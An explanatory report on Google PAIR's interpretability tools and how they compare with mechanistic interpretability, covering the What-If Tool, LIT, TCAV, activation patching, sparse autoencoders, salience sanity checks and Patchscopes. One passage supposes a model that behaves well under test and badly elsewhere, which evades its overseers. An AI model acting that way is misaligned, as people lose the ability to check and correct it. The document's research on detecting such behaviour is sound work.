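# Google PAIR's approach to interpretability, compared with mechanistic interpretability and alignment research

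## What did PAIR build, and how does its approach differ from mechanistic interpretability?

People + AI Research (PAIR) is a team at Google that makes interactive tools, design guides and visual essays to help people understand machine-learning models. Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg, longtime collaborators in data visualisation, founded it in 2017. Its tools belong to interpretability, the study of why models produce the outputs they do. Most current models are neural networks, which turn an input into an output through layers of arithmetic. Training sets the numbers in that arithmetic, so developers cannot tell from the code why a model produced an output.

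Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, another strand of the same field, try to identify the internal parts and computations that produce a network's behaviour. Many hope their results will help with alignment, the aim of making AI systems pursue what people intend, even when nobody is checking. Alignment research also includes training methods and behavioural tests that don't require looking at a model's internals.

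### The team and its status

In *PAIR*, Wattenberg and Viégas announced the team on 10 July 2017 and described its subject as the "human side" of AI. They asked how to help engineers and researchers build and understand machine-learning systems, how AI might support domain experts such as doctors, farmers and musicians in their work, and how to make the technology inclusive for everyday users. PAIR's first two tools, Facets Overview and Facets Dive, displayed training data, because machine-learning engineers have to debug their data as well as their code.

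By May 2023 PAIR was part of the Responsible AI and Human-Centered Technology team in Google Research, according to *Responsible AI at Google Research* by PAIR's co-leads, Dixon and Terry (2023). It is now part of Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory. Researcher Ian Tenney's personal page placed it there in September 2025, as did the Berkman Klein Center's *Martin Wattenberg* profile in February 2026. The profile lists Wattenberg, a PAIR co-founder who was by then a Harvard professor, as a part-time member.

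PAIR appears to be still active, though its leadership has changed. In June 2026 its website described a multidisciplinary team at Google. Google Research's undated staff page, *Lucas Dixon*, lists him as directing research at Google DeepMind and says he "previously" co-led PAIR. In September 2026 Viégas was still a principal scientist at Google and also held a chair at Harvard, according to the Kempner Institute's *Fernanda Viégas* profile.

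### Changing an input and rerunning the model

In the What-If Tool, a user changes an input, runs the model again and compares the outputs. Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues (2019), in *The What-If Tool*, classed it as a "black box" tool, meaning that it uses only a model's inputs and outputs. They chose this approach because users often cannot access a model's internals, and because people in usability studies disliked writing the model-specific code needed to view them.

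The running example uses census data and two models that predict whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. The models disagree about one person. The user raises that person's capital gain from $3,411 to $20,000 and reruns the neural network, and its score for "high income" rises from 0.336 to 0.991.

A user can also ask the opposite question: who is the most similar person to receive the other prediction? By default, the tool measures the distance between two people, a and b, as

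d(a, b) = Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ| / σᵢ + Σ pⱼ

The first sum runs over numeric features, such as age, and divides each difference by that feature's standard deviation in the dataset. The second runs over the categories on which the two people differ, such as occupation, and pⱼ is the probability that two people in the dataset share a value for that category. In the census example, the nearest high earner had a capital gain of $0, which seems odd because raising the gain had also changed the prediction. A plot of the score against capital gain showed that the network had learned to associate small gains with low income and large gains with high income, but a gain of zero, which about 90% of people had, with neither.

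People have used the tool to find faults in working systems. A researcher at a large technology company loaded 2,000 examples and noticed that one feature, which should have mattered a good deal, never affected the prediction. A bug was keeping the feature from reaching the model in production. Wexler and colleagues first intended the tool for journalists, activists and civil society groups, but using it requires a trained model and a dataset, so they ended up designing it for people with some experience of machine learning.

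PAIR and Google's Language team applied the same approach to text in LIT, originally the Language Interpretability Tool and now the Learning Interpretability Tool. In *The Language Interpretability Tool*, Tenney, Wexler and colleagues (2020) tested how a model that labels film reviews as positive or negative handles negation. The model correctly labeled all 56 test sentences containing "not". To check whether this success was robust, they took the negative review "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie" and generated a salience map, which scores each part of an input by its estimated influence on the output. The map highlighted "not" and "ultimate". Removing "not" made the prediction strongly positive, and replacing "ultimate" with "worst" made it mildly positive. In this workflow, users consult the map to decide which words to edit, then edit them to test how they affect the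 prediction.

LIT can also show whether an error is part of a pattern. The same paper examines a model that identifies whom a pronoun refers to. When the pronoun referred to a worker in a male-dominated occupation, the model was right 83% of the time with male pronouns and 37.5% of the time with female ones.

### Scoring the parts of a prompt

The large language models behind chatbots and similar products can take prompts of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words), too many for a user to check one by one. Sequence Salience, a LIT module, lets the user select part of the model's answer, then shades the earlier text according to its estimated influence on that part.

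Tenney, Mullins and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience*, give the calculation as computer code. In mathematical notation it is

sᵢ = ‖ ∂L / ∂eᵢ ‖₂, where L = Σ mₜ ℓₜ

Here ℓₜ is the loss for output token t, which rises as the model gives that token a lower probability. The mask mₜ is 1 for the tokens the user selected and 0 for the rest. The embedding eᵢ is the list of numbers that represents input token i when it enters the network. The gradient ∂L/∂eᵢ measures how fast the loss changes as each of those numbers changes, and the double bars denote its length, so a gradient of (3, 4) gives a score of 5. The module then adds the scores of all the tokens in a word, sentence or paragraph, so a long passage can get a high total from many small scores.

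Such a score describes sensitivity to tiny changes in the numbers, but real edits make larger changes. Tenney and colleagues accept that most salience methods "do not causally predict model behavior" and treat the scores as useful hints, which is why the module puts the prompt editor next to the map. In one of their cases, a model was failing an arithmetic problem, so they removed some distracting annotations from the prompt. The salience map became more focused on the right numbers, but the model still got the sum wrong. A separate literature examines whether such maps mislead people more generally.

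### Testing for a concept

Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) examines a model's internal activations. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) designed TCAV to work on existing models without retraining and to require little or no expertise in machine learning. Both PAIR founders co-wrote the paper, and PAIR later built TCAV into LIT.

Suppose a user wants to know whether stripes matter to an image model's recognition of zebras. The user collects some pictures of striped things and some random pictures, and runs both sets through the network. At a chosen layer, the network computes a list of numbers for each picture, its activation. If we think of each activation as a point in space, the method fits a flat boundary that separates the striped points from the random ones. The direction v, at right angles to the boundary and pointing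 to the striped side, stands for the concept. For each zebra picture x, TCAV then calculates

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

where f(x) is the picture's activation and h is the rest of the network, up to its score for "zebra". A positive S(x) means that a small step in the striped direction would raise the zebra score. The final TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which S(x) is positive. A score of 0.9 would mean that the step helps for 90% of them, though it would not say by how much.

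Any set of pictures, even a meaningless one, produces some direction. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random pictures, and keep a concept only if its scores differ reliably from 0.5. They used this check to rule out a spurious result in which "dotted" seemed important for zebras.

They also tested TCAV on a task where they roughly knew the right answer. They wrote captions on pictures of cabs and cucumbers, some of them wrong, and trained four networks on different mixtures. Each network's accuracy on pictures without captions showed how much it relied on the image, and the TCAV scores closely matched that measure. They then applied TCAV to a model that grades diabetic eye disease. For the mildest grade, TCAV gave a high score to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with the next grade up, and the model did often confuse the two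 grades. The doctor advising the team said she would like to tell the model to give that sign less weight.

### How mechanistic researchers work

A LIT user usually starts from a single output. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) contrast the question "Why did my model make this particular decision?" with their own field's question, "How did my model solve this general class of problems?" To answer the second question, researchers break a network into parts, form hypotheses about what the parts do, and test them.

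Activation patching is a standard test that replaces an activation in one run of a model with the matching activation from another run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompts "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in", which differ only in the landmark. The researcher runs the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs the Colosseum prompt but replaces one activation with its saved counterpart. If the model's answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carries information about the landmark. The researcher repeats the swap across the network's layers and components to find where the information is.

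The direction of the swap determines what it tests. Copying an activation from a run that works into one that fails tests whether it is enough to restore the behaviour, while copying the other way tests whether the behaviour depends on it. If an output requires both component A and component B, restoring A alone will do nothing, but breaking A will destroy the output. If either component is enough, restoring A will restore the output, but breaking A alone will do nothing. Some networks also contain backup components that compensate when a researcher disables the usual one, which makes the usual one look less important than it is. Even a clear result applies only to the kind of prompts in the experiment.

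Swapping one activation at a time can also miss effects that depend on several parts together. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) calculates that, for one family of possible interactions in an idealised network, single swaps cannot detect 30.0% of the dimensions when two sites are involved and 71.4% when there are five.

Patching also leaves open which parts to test. Individual neurons make poor units because, as Sharkey and colleagues explain, a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to find better ones. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite the first network's activations as sums of a few features. In its basic form, it takes an activation x and computes

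z = ReLU(Wx + b) and x̂ = Dz + c

The list z usually has many more entries than x, and ReLU turns negative entries into zeros. Each remaining entry says how strongly one feature is present, and the columns of D are the features' directions in activation space. Training adjusts W, D, b and c to make the following sum small:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ zⱼ

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. A researcher then looks at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and gives it a name, such as "mentions of allergies". The name is a guess that needs testing, for example by turning the feature up or down and watching the output. In TCAV the user chooses the concept, whereas a sparse autoencoder learns features the user didn't specify, some of which may have no clear meaning.

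### One wrong answer, examined twice

In this invented example, a restaurant asks a language model whether diners can eat particular dishes. The prompt is few-shot, meaning it includes some solved cases before the new one. The solved cases answer Yes to lemon sorbet for a diner who avoids dairy, Yes to prawn curry for one who avoids shellfish, and Yes to grilled trout for one who avoids gluten. The developer typed the second Yes by mistake. When a new diner who avoids eggs asks about the quiche, the model wrongly answers Yes.

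A LIT user selects that answer and asks for salience by sentence. The prawn curry case accounts for 46% of the total score and the quiche question for 21%. The user rereads the curry case, spots the mistake and changes its answer to No. The model now answers No about the quiche. The model may only have been following a run of three Yeses, so the user puts the mistake back and changes the trout case to No instead. The model answers Yes again. Both edited prompts contain two Yeses and one No, so the count of answers cannot explain the difference. The user then corrects the prompt.

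A mechanistic researcher keeps both the faulty prompt and the corrected one, which differ by a single word. She measures the model's raw score for "No" minus its raw score for "Yes", and gets −1.5 on the faulty prompt and +2.0 on the corrected one. Then she copies activations from the corrected run into the faulty run:

| Activation she replaces | "No" minus "Yes" |
|---|---|
| None | −1.5 |
| Layer 5, at the curry answer | +1.8 |
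| Layer 20, at the curry answer | −1.4 |
| Layer 20, at the end of the prompt | +1.7 |
| One attention head in layer 14, at the end of the prompt | +0.6 |

Early in the network, the information that matters is at the curry answer. By layer 20 it has reached the end of the prompt, where the model produces its reply. Attention heads are components that carry information between positions, and the one in layer 14 carries enough of it to change the answer by itself. The researcher now hypothesizes that this head copies the answer from the most similar solved case. To test this, she would need many other prompts and swaps in the reverse direction. This work helps the restaurant no more than correcting the typo did, but it might explain a whole family of mistakes, including some in prompts that nobody has written yet.

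### The two approaches compared

| | PAIR's tools | Mechanistic interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Intended user | Developers, data scientists and subject experts | Mostly researchers who can program with a model's internals |
| Object explained | A prediction, a group of errors, or a class's sensitivity to a chosen concept | The components and computations behind a kind of behaviour |
| Standard of success | The user finds a fault or settles a question about the model | The account predicts the effect of interventions and new inputs |
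| Link to alignment | Mostly indirect, through debugging, fairness and public understanding | A stated aim for much of the field, including monitoring for dangerous behaviour |

PAIR's standard of success is easier to meet and to check, since someone either finds the production bug or does not. Sharkey and colleagues want knowledge of a network's mechanisms that lets people predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or achieve some other practical goal. They say the field still has "considerable distance to cover".

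The harder standard could be useful for alignment. Editing inputs reveals how a model behaves only on the inputs somebody thought to try. If a model behaved well under test and badly elsewhere, a LIT user might never type a prompt that exposed the bad behavior. A researcher who had found the mechanism responsible would not have to find such a prompt by chance. In one step in this direction, Marks and Tegmark used activation patching to locate representations of truth in the language model LLaMA-2, according to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025). But patching also depends on prompts that a researcher chose, so looking inside a network does not by itself remove the problem.

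PAIR's researchers have also cared about the values that models reflect, usually in everyday matters such as fairness. Kim and colleagues wrote that one reason for interpretability is to ensure that models "reflect our values", and they tested image models for sensitivity to gender and race. The What-If Tool lets users adjust a model's decision threshold to meet different definitions of fairness. These problems arise in systems already in use, whereas much mechanistic work is aimed at more capable future systems whose behaviour may be harder for people to check.

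### Where the line blurs

PAIR studies model internals as well as inputs and outputs. TCAV reads activations, and Sharkey and colleagues, including Wattenberg, treat the search for human concepts inside a network as one of two main approaches within mechanistic interpretability. Sequence Salience needs access inside the model to compute gradients, and its developers suggest code that resembles Garcon, a tool Anthropic built for research on model internals. Google DeepMind also has a separate mechanistic interpretability team, so Google now employs researchers in both traditions.

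Visual interfaces have spread to mechanistic methods. *Interpreto* (2025) presents a software library that both scores parts of the input and analyzes concepts in activations. At Harvard, Viégas and Wattenberg led work on a dashboard that shows users what a chatbot has assumed about them, such as their age or gender. The idea came from a conversation in Portuguese in which Viégas asked ChatGPT what to wear to a formal work event (Berkman Klein Center, 2025). It recommended a suit and addressed her as a man. When she suggested a dress, it agreed and switched to addressing her as a woman.

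PatchLens comes closest to serving PAIR's original audience. It runs activation patching in a web browser, where a user drags a cell from one prompt's grid onto another's to swap the activations. The nearest precedent its makers found was PAIR's interactive essay on Patchscopes, a method for putting activations into words. That essay offers only fixed examples. In *PatchLens*, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) compared the tool with Transformer Explainer, a popular teaching tool, in a study of 61 people without a machine-learning background. Of the 32 people who used PatchLens, 21 wrote their own prompts, against 1 of 29 in the other group. The PatchLens users also found the work less mentally demanding. The test of what participants had learned was inconclusive.

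## Can explanation tools mislead the people who use them?

Explanation tools can mislead people in two ways. An explanation may be unfaithful, meaning it doesn't reflect what the model computes, or it may be faithful but still leave people too confident in the model. Better methods can reduce unfaithfulness, but they won't help someone who trusts a model too much after only glancing at an accurate chart.

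### Maps that ignore the model

A salience map often looks sensible because it highlights the object in a photograph, but it can do that without depending on the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that a simple edge detector, which uses no model, produces images much like some salience maps. Most of them worked at Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups, and they included Been Kim, first author of the TCAV paper.

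They devised two tests. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and redrew the map at each step. This destroys what the network learned, so a map that depends on that learning should change. In the second, they trained a new network on images with shuffled labels. Such a network can memorise its training set but does no better than chance on new images. If its maps match those of a properly trained network, the maps cannot be explaining how images relate to their labels.

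Plain gradients, taken at each pixel, passed the randomisation test, as did GradCAM, which takes gradients at a late layer of the network. Guided BackProp, which discards negative values as it works backwards through the network, failed, as did Guided GradCAM, which combines Guided BackProp with GradCAM. The maps from these two methods hardly changed, however many layers the researchers randomised.

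Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. This method compares an input x with a baseline x̄, such as a black image, and adds up the gradients along the straight path between them:

IG(x) = (x − x̄) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα

Here S is the score for the class. In a map of a photograph of a bird, the bird's outline stayed visible even after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers. The signs of the map's scores became scrambled almost at once, so the map no longer distinguished evidence for the class from evidence against it. The outline survives partly because the factor (x − x̄) makes the map's score zero wherever the picture matches the baseline, whatever the gradient. Someone comparing the maps by eye could easily miss that one came from a partly randomised network.

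PAIR's Sequence Salience uses the length of the plain gradient, so it belongs to the family of methods that passed these tests, although the tests used images, not text.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replied that the failures may come from the choice of pictures. A standard image of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so the maps for a trained network and a random one might both reasonably highlight it, and a match between them is weak evidence about the method. They built tasks in which the right map should differ between the two networks. In one, they placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided BackProp and plain gradients both highlighted just the espresso for the trained network, but highlighted both photographs for a random one.

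Yona and Greenfeld's reply shows that Guided BackProp maps can depend on the model. But in the original task, a developer using these maps on an ordinary photograph of one object still could not tell a working network from a broken one. Yona and Greenfeld also tested only random weights, not shuffled labels. They accept that a useful map must depend on the model, but they think this requirement is too weak to show which method is best.

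### What attribution scores leave open

Users often want to know how a prediction would change if one feature changed a little. A map can depend on the model and still not show this. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that a large class of scoring methods, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP, cannot in general predict this change better than random guessing. SHAP is a popular method that uses game theory to divide the credit for a prediction among the features.

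Methods in this class have two properties. They are complete, which means that the scores φⱼ add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output over the baseline:

Σ φⱼ = f(x) − E[f(X)]

They are also linear, meaning that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model.

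Suppose a loan model with one feature, x, gives a score of 0 at the baseline, x = 0, and a score of 1 to an applicant with x = 1. Completeness requires the attribution to be 1. In one such model, the score rises steadily, with f(x) = x. In another, it climbs to 2 at x = 0.5 and then falls, with f(x) = 3 − 2x. Both models give the same attribution, but raising x helps the applicant under the first and hurts her under the second. The plain gradient at x = 1 distinguishes the models, since it is 1 for the first and −2 for the second.

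The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around the input, and that the baseline includes values outside the range the user is asking about, as a black image or an ordinary training set usually does. It also assumes that the class of possible models includes ones that behave the same way near the input but in many different ways elsewhere, as is true of neural networks of reasonable size.

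This is a worst-case result, and a user who knew that the model was linear, for example, could do better. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on average in tests on eight standard datasets. The mistake has practical consequences. They cite researchers studying clinical trials who took scores near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival, a conclusion that doesn't follow from the scores.

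*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) calls the theorem unsurprising, because nobody should expect a linear summary to capture a highly non-linear model. Its own result is bleaker, since it finds that attribution fails even for very simple functions if they contain one group of correlated features. As a remedy, it proposes scoring groups of features together. Sequence Salience only adds up token scores to get its sentence scores, so they don't automatically gain the benefit of group scoring.

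Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the more direct approach of deciding exactly what you want to know, then running the model many times with different inputs. The What-If Tool already supports this. Its plot of predicted income against capital gain showed the relationship reversing direction, which a single attribution score would have hidden.

### Illusions inside the model

Researchers who read a model's activations face similar problems. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021), a Google Research paper that PAIR's founders, Viégas and Wattenberg, co-wrote, documents one of them in a language model that represents each sentence as a list of 768 numbers. A common way to interpret one of these numbers, or neurons, is to find the sentences that activate it most strongly and look for what they share.

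For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question-and-answer site Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, so the neuron seemed to detect song titles. But the top sentences from a set of Wikipedia passages began with dates and described events such as a wartime air battle. In a collection of novels, the top sentences described characters taking out objects, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie.

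To see how common this was, annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top-ranked or random. They also looked at the top sentences for random directions, meaning arbitrary mixtures of the 768 neurons. Both annotators found a pattern in:

| What selected the ten sentences | Sets with a pattern |
|---|---|
| A single neuron | 80% of 25 |
| A random direction | 82% of 33 |
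| Random choice | 14% of 29 |

The patterns were mostly real, since random sentences rarely had one. But random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, so a pattern is poor evidence that a neuron is a meaningful unit. Each neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average across the study's four text collections.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to three causes. Each collection occupies its own region of the model's activation space, so each collection's top sentences come from a different region. Within a region, similar sentences sit close together, so the most extreme ones in almost any direction tend to resemble each other. Annotators also sometimes see patterns that aren't there.

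The model did contain some more general directions. The researchers checked whether particular words became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation rose. This held within a single collection for 23% to 30% of the pairs of neurons and words they examined, but in all four collections for only 1.9%, which is still far more than chance would produce. Similarly, a name that fits a sparse autoencoder feature in one collection needs testing on others.

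A second illusion arises when researchers simplify a model to make it easier to study. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, including Lucas Dixon, who has co-led PAIR, studied this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2024). They trained small networks to close brackets in sequences such as "( [ ] { } )". To choose the right closing bracket, the network has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. It does this with attention, which compares lists of numbers at different positions. The researchers reduced these lists to the few dimensions along which they varied most.

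The simplified network, with only four dimensions, made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket structures. On new structures, the original still performed almost perfectly, but the simplified version often disagreed with it. The simplification seems to have kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, but lost finer details that the network needed for new structures.

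Studying a simplified network can also lead people to overestimate the original. When the researchers made the network attend only to its highest-scoring position, the simplified version matched the original on new structures but slightly outperformed it on more deeply nested ones.

Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in a code-completion network trained on Java. Its simplified versions matched it less well on other programming languages, especially in tasks that require precise copying. Simplifying one attention head reduced agreement with the original network on repeated words to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in other languages. More deeply nested Java code, however, produced no clear gap. These networks were small, and the experiments simplified one component at a time, so the size of the problem in large language models is uncertain. The finding still matters for the hope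 that mechanistic work will predict how a model behaves in untested situations, because a simplified account can look almost perfect on familiar data and fail on unfamiliar data.

### A dispute over patching

Activation patching seems safer, because the researcher intervenes in the model and watches the output. A finer version replaces only the part of an activation that lies along one direction v, in the hope of finding where the model stores a particular piece of information. If a and b are the component's activations on two prompts, patching from the first into the second gives

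b + (a·v − b·v)v

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can mislead, using a tiny network that copies its input x to its output. Its three hidden units hold (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit has no effect on the output, and the second is always zero, so the output comes entirely from the third.

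Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along the direction that mixes the first two units equally, changes the hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The network seems to store its input along this direction, although the patch leaves the third unit unchanged. The output changes because the patch uses the difference between the inputs in the first unit, which is disconnected from the output, to activate the second, which is normally dormant.

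They then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, using unfinished sentences in which, for example, Mary and John go shopping and John then hands some milk to somebody. The model should supply "Mary". They searched one layer for a direction that seemed to carry the order of the names. Patching along it reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%. The reduction fell to 13.5% after they removed the direction's disconnected part, which could not affect the layer's output. Replacing the layer's entire activation didn't reduce the preference at all. A direction in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, kept most of its effect in the same test. It reduced the preference by 140.7% before they removed the disconnected part and by 127.5% afterwards. A reduction above 100% means that the model on average came to prefer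 the wrong name.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". Several of them had developed the search method that Makelov and colleagues used. They show that in the tiny network, even the third unit fails the test. If you remove the part of its direction that cannot affect the output, the same patch from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5. Everyone agrees that this unit produces the network's output, so failing the test is not enough by itself to identify an illusion.

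They also doubt the evidence from GPT-2, where the suspect direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. They read this as a failure to find anything. They add that the percentage reductions can exaggerate an effect, because a model whose confidence in the right answer falls from 50.5% to 50.25% has lost about half its preference without changing its answer. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components often contribute to one behaviour, so a partial shift from one of them can matter.

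The two groups agree on much of the data. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they too found a strong direction in the residual stream and a very weak one in the suspect layer. Their argument against the test is convincing, but a patch that changes the output still doesn't prove that the model normally uses the patched direction. Researchers could both look for further evidence about the surrounding mechanism, as Makelov and colleagues want, and find directions using many examples and test them on new ones, as Wu and colleagues want.

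### What happens when people use the tools

People still have to interpret an explanation, even a perfectly faithful one. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists explore a model that predicts income from census data. Six of them used a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up one curve for each feature, so charts of the curves show how the model itself works. The other five used SHAP to explain a more complex model.

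The researchers had prepared six common problems for participants to find. In one, they had replaced the ages of 10% of high earners with 38, the average age, which made predicted income jump at 38. Participants found an average of 2.5 of the six problems, but rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One GAM user noticed the jump at 38 and accepted it: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." The chart accurately showed what the model had learned, but the user mistakenly took that as a reason to trust the model.

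In a follow-up survey of 197 people, some saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. These people had less confidence in the model, but they were about as willing as the others to deploy it.

Neither part of that study had a group without tools, so it could not show whether the tools made people worse at the task. A later experiment had such a group and included PAIR's What-If Tool. In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) assigned 119 machine-learning practitioners to five groups and asked each person five multiple-choice questions about a model trained on similar census data.

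| Group | Correct answers | Minutes | Mental effort (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ready-made explanations | 59.2% | 19.7 | 4.2 |
| GAM charts | 44.2% | 3.9 | 3.3 |
| SHAP charts | 42.4% | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| Microsoft's Explanation Dashboard | 40.9% | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| Google's What-If Tool | 41.7% | 4.6 | 4.7 |

The 23 people who used the What-If Tool scored about 17 percentage points lower than the group without ready-made explanations, and spent about a quarter as long. Users found the interactive tools tiring and often guessed, although the researchers had expected such tools to encourage careful thought. One What-If Tool user called the interface "extremely burdensome to navigate". The GAM group's charts were faithful by design, but its accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the other groups with tools, which suggests that unfaithful explanations were not the main problem.

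The comparison group did have optional hints containing code, a link to an explanation package and, for one question, the same kind of chart that the other groups saw. Its members also read more documentation and wrote more code. So the experiment mainly compares explanations that people receive with explanations they have to work out for themselves. It used one dataset and one short set of questions, and the researchers acknowledge that the set-up may have added to the effort. The result doesn't contradict the reports of developers finding real bugs with the What-If Tool, since those developers were investigating their own models and had reason to persist. But the experiment is still a controlled test in which a PAIR tool did badly.

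In the 2024 experiment, people's confidence was a poor indicator of their understanding. Those who gave more accurate answers tended to be less confident in them, although this finding was exploratory.

Explanations can reduce overreliance. Kaur and colleagues cite an experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which people solved mazes with an AI's help. The researchers varied the pay for good performance and the difficulty of the explanations, and found less overreliance under some conditions. This fits the theory behind the 2024 experiment, that people stop looking once an answer seems good enough, because better pay or an easier check gives them a reason to keep looking.

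Benabdallah (2026), in *Interpretative Interfaces*, blames the form of explanations. She argues that they "tend toward closure", presenting the system's account as the final word, and lists the What-If Tool among her examples. The tool doesn't fit this criticism well, because its central feature lets users change the input themselves. She proposes an interface that would let readers follow a word through a language model's layers and annotate what they find. The design is still in progress and hasn't been tested with users. The 2024 experiment gives some reason for caution about it, since giving people more things to click did not make them more accurate. The most accurate group differed from the others in that its members had to look for the explanations themselves.

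## What have PAIR's researchers found inside language models?

The BERT study showed that naming a neuron by looking at the sentences that activate it is unreliable. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024), by a Google Research team that included Lucas Dixon, proposed having a language model describe activations instead. The method takes an activation from one prompt and inserts it into a second prompt, which is written so that the model's continuation puts the activation's content into words. PAIR hosts the code.

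### How a Patchscope works

Researchers usually patch activations to see whether the output changes. With a Patchscope, they do it to find out what an activation contains.

Caciularu and Ghandeharioun (2024) give a small example in *Patchscopes*, a blog post with the same title as the paper. The source prompt begins "Patchscopes is robust. It helps interpret", and the researcher wants to know how the model interprets "It" after four layers. She runs the prompt and saves the layer 4 activation at "It". Then she runs a target prompt, "cat->cat; 135->135; hello->hello; ?", which leads the model to repeat whatever is in the last position. She replaces the activation at the question mark with the saved one, and the model generates "Patchscopes". So by layer 4, the activation at "It" already carries information about the noun the pronoun refers to.

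In general, let h be the activation at one position and layer of the source prompt. The patch is

h̄ ← f(h)

where h̄ is the activation that it replaces in the target run. The user makes five choices:

| Choice | What it controls |
|---|---|
| Target prompt, T | What the model is led to reveal about the activation |
| Target position, i* | Which token's activation the patch replaces |
| Transformation, f | Whether the activation changes on the way; f(h) = h leaves it alone |
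| Target model, M* | Which model does the describing: the one under study or another |
| Target layer, ℓ* | How much computation follows the patch |

Several older methods turn out to be Patchscopes with particular settings. The logit lens, from 2020, estimates what a model would predict if it stopped at a middle layer. It computes

p = softmax(W h)

Here W is the matrix that the model normally applies after its last layer to score every token in its vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The logit lens is a Patchscope in which the source and target models are the same, f(h) = h, and the target layer is the last layer. The target prompt makes no difference, because no layers remain in which the rest of it could affect the result. The tuned lens is the same except that researchers train the transformation, f(h) = Ah + b.

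Both lenses skip the layers between the activation and the output, but the word-repetition prompt lets the model use them. Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested how well each method could predict a model's next token from an earlier activation. In four models, the repetition prompt, which needs no training, did best from layer 10 onwards. All the methods did worse in the first ten layers, where the tuned lens was slightly ahead.

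### "Alexander the Great", layer by layer

The last token of "Alexander the Great" is "Great", which could end or begin many names. To see when a model works out which one it is reading, the researchers saved the activation at that token after each layer. Their target prompt listed Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung, each with a short description, and ended with "x". They put the saved activation in place of the x, and the model continued the pattern by describing it. Pythia 12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters, produced these continuations:

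| Layer | Continuation |
|---|---|
| 1 | "Britain: Country in the European Union" |
| 2 | "Wall Street Crash of 1929: Financial crisis in the United States" |
| 3 | "Wall Street Bubble: The Great Depression" |
| 4 | "Wall Street: Wall Street in New York City" |
| 5 | A description of an "Ancient Greek ruler" |

At layer 1, the activation seems to represent little more than "Great", which the model continues as "Great Britain". By layer 5, it also represents "Alexander". The researchers think it represents "the Great" between those layers, as in "the Great Depression", but this is their interpretation of some odd text about Wall Street.

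For other names, the sequence of descriptions differs between models. Vicuna 13B described "Will Smith" as the Smithsonian and a rock band before the actor, while Pythia 12B started with the gunmaker Smith & Wesson. The researchers also tested 400 names, half popular and half obscure, on two sizes of Vicuna. The descriptions became more similar to Wikipedia's over the first five layers, then slowly less similar.

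The method itself may cause the later decline. Vicuna 13B's descriptions of "Paris Hilton" changed from a type of pasta to hotels to the socialite, but at layer 7 the model generated "Placeholder for a variable or concept", which describes the x in the prompt. In these tests the researchers inserted each activation at the layer it came from, so a patch at layer 7 left the original x in the earlier layers, where later tokens could still draw on it.

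In PAIR's interactive essay *Can Large Language Models Explain Their Internal Mechanisms?*, Hussein, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2024) inserted every activation at the first layer instead. This leaves less of the x to interfere. It also makes layers easier to compare, because only the activation changes between runs. In a 40-layer model, they found that names typically became identifiable within the first 20 layers.

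### Extracting facts and correcting answers

Researchers often check whether an activation contains a fact by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts the fact from the activation. Unlike a Patchscope, a probe needs labelled examples and can only choose among the answers in its training set. To find a country's currency with a Patchscope, a researcher takes the activation at "States" from a passage that mentions the United States, inserts it in place of "x" in the prompt "The official currency of x", and checks whether the dollar appears in the next 20 tokens the model generates.

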